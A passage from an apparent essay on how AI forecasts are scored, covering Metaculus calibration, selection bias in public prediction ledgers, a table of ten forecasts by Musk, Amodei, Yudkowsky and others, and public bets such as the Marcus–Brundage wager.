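Both forecasts beat the baselines, but the baselines are weak. If 29% of the yes/no questions had resolved as yes, someone who knew only that share and answered 29% every time would have scored 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.206, about the same as the community's 0.207. The questions may also have been hard, though. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd with the community's probabilities, and that crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

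Metaculus published the analysis to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", with a Brier score of 0.237. According to Metaculus, that figure came from a small subset of its questions.

### Who chooses the list

Brooks, the State of AI Report and Metaculus all fixed their lists of predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. People who compile public ledgers usually choose the entries after the outcomes are known, and their selection can determine how accurate the forecasters appear.

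AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI. In September 2026 it listed 11, of which five had settled and one had come true. The correct one was Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two AI models independently check the site's verdicts. That may catch grading mistakes, but it cannot correct for a selection that favors bold claims because they attract attention.

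The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has only two categories, "open" and "closed (falsified)", so it has no category for forecasts that come true. It lists Yudkowsky's failed predictions from 1996 and 2001. It also attributes the doubtful 1970 *Life* magazine quotation to Marvin Minsky, who called it made up, and gives a 2021 deadline to a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had said only "now or in the near future".

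Other scorecards track different people. AI Prophecy Index (2025) follows the researchers Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, all known for detailed arguments about AI's future.

Ten real forecasts show how much the choice matters. I picked them to make the point, so their overall success rate means nothing.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Musk: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Too fast |
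| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Too fast |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Too fast |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Too fast |
| Yudkowsky: AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Right |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 | Right |
| Hypermind: a top score of 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: the costliest training run by the end of 2024 costs $35 million | Too slow |
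| LEAP experts: a top score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Too slow |
| Marcus: rapid progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Too slow |

A ledger of the first five forecasts would show one success and four overestimates of AI, and its headline could be "AI never lives up to the hype". A ledger of the last five would also show one success, but the four misses would be underestimates, so its headline could be "Experts keep underestimating AI". An archive of failures would list only the eight wrong forecasts. Someone who saw all ten would find two successes and four errors in each direction.

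### Bets

A bet fixes in advance which prediction will be scored and on what terms, and it gives each side a reason to object to loose wording. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, describes a bet between Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It lists ten tasks for AI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

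At those odds, Brundage should want to be at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000), while the bet makes sense for Marcus at any chance above 9%. Readers can therefore infer much more about Brundage's confidence than about Marcus's. Losing is also less of a penalty than it looks, because both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

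The tasks in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three others are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. If AI did everything on the list except those three, Brundage would still lose. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

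The bet is still open. In September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero" (*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, 2026). Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count looks low. Claude has since helped produce a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI may be close to the tenth task, converting ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check. But the amended terms require success on 20 papers out of 20. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of progress on the Nobel-caliber task because Alpöge guided the work, as Marcus (2026) rightly notes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*.

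Other bets have led people to change their minds publicly. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had helped clarify that tenth task, bet in 2025 that AI would not write a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that the market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would profit on average only if the chance of a crash was above one in six. Remmelt lowered an earlier estimate to one in four, then wrote in a comment on the post that it was more like one in eight. That put the estimate below the break-even point, and few pundits publicly acknowledge that they now expect to lose.

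People can also decline to bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to a bet on the future of AI. Marcus later offered $1 million twice and says Musk never replied.

### Accuracy and attention

Forecasters choose whether to score their own predictions, and they have an incentive not to, because a published record makes them easier to criticize. Critics can quote the State of AI Report's 48% success rate, but they have no such figure for a pundit who keeps no record. Brooks, Cotra and the AI Futures Project have all published their own mistakes, so readers can hold those mistakes against them more easily than they can hold Musk's against him.

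Marcus complains that reporters rarely ask about Musk's record. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. On August 31, 2026 he wrote that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says The Information reported a batch of Musk's new predictions without evaluating any of them, though he credits journalists at *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* with challenging Musk and Altman. His complaint is one critic's impression, and some of his own predictions have failed, but it fits the lack of visible consequences for Musk's missed driverless-car deadlines. It is too early to tell whether Ed Zitron will lose readers because of the audit of his predictions.

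There is better evidence that past scores can identify people worth listening to. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, who are chosen by their scores, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. Metaculus's figures are less clear, because giving more weight to accurate forecasters and making the combined forecast more extreme improved its yes/no forecasts but slightly worsened its numerical ones.

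It is also unclear whether grading your own predictions in public makes you more accurate. With half credit for partial hits, the State of AI Report's predictions scored 58% from 2018 to 2021 and 56% from 2022 to 2025. The scores did not improve, though the authors may have chosen harder questions over time. None of these results measure whether a published score changes who gets interviewed or funded.

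AI is making predictions much easier to score. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster graded ten predictions with a lot of help from two AI models, and the person who audited Zitron's predictions used ChatGPT to find ones to check. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that a startup called Preseen was trying to score news pundits' records to decide which pundits its forecasting system should use. The effort involved is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for leaving old forecasts unchecked, but somebody still has to choose which predictions to score and interpret the vague ones.

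Preseen's developers have a practical reason to care about the scores, since one of them turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. A pundit with a poor record would lose influence over Preseen's forecasts, but could keep every reader who wants something other than accuracy.
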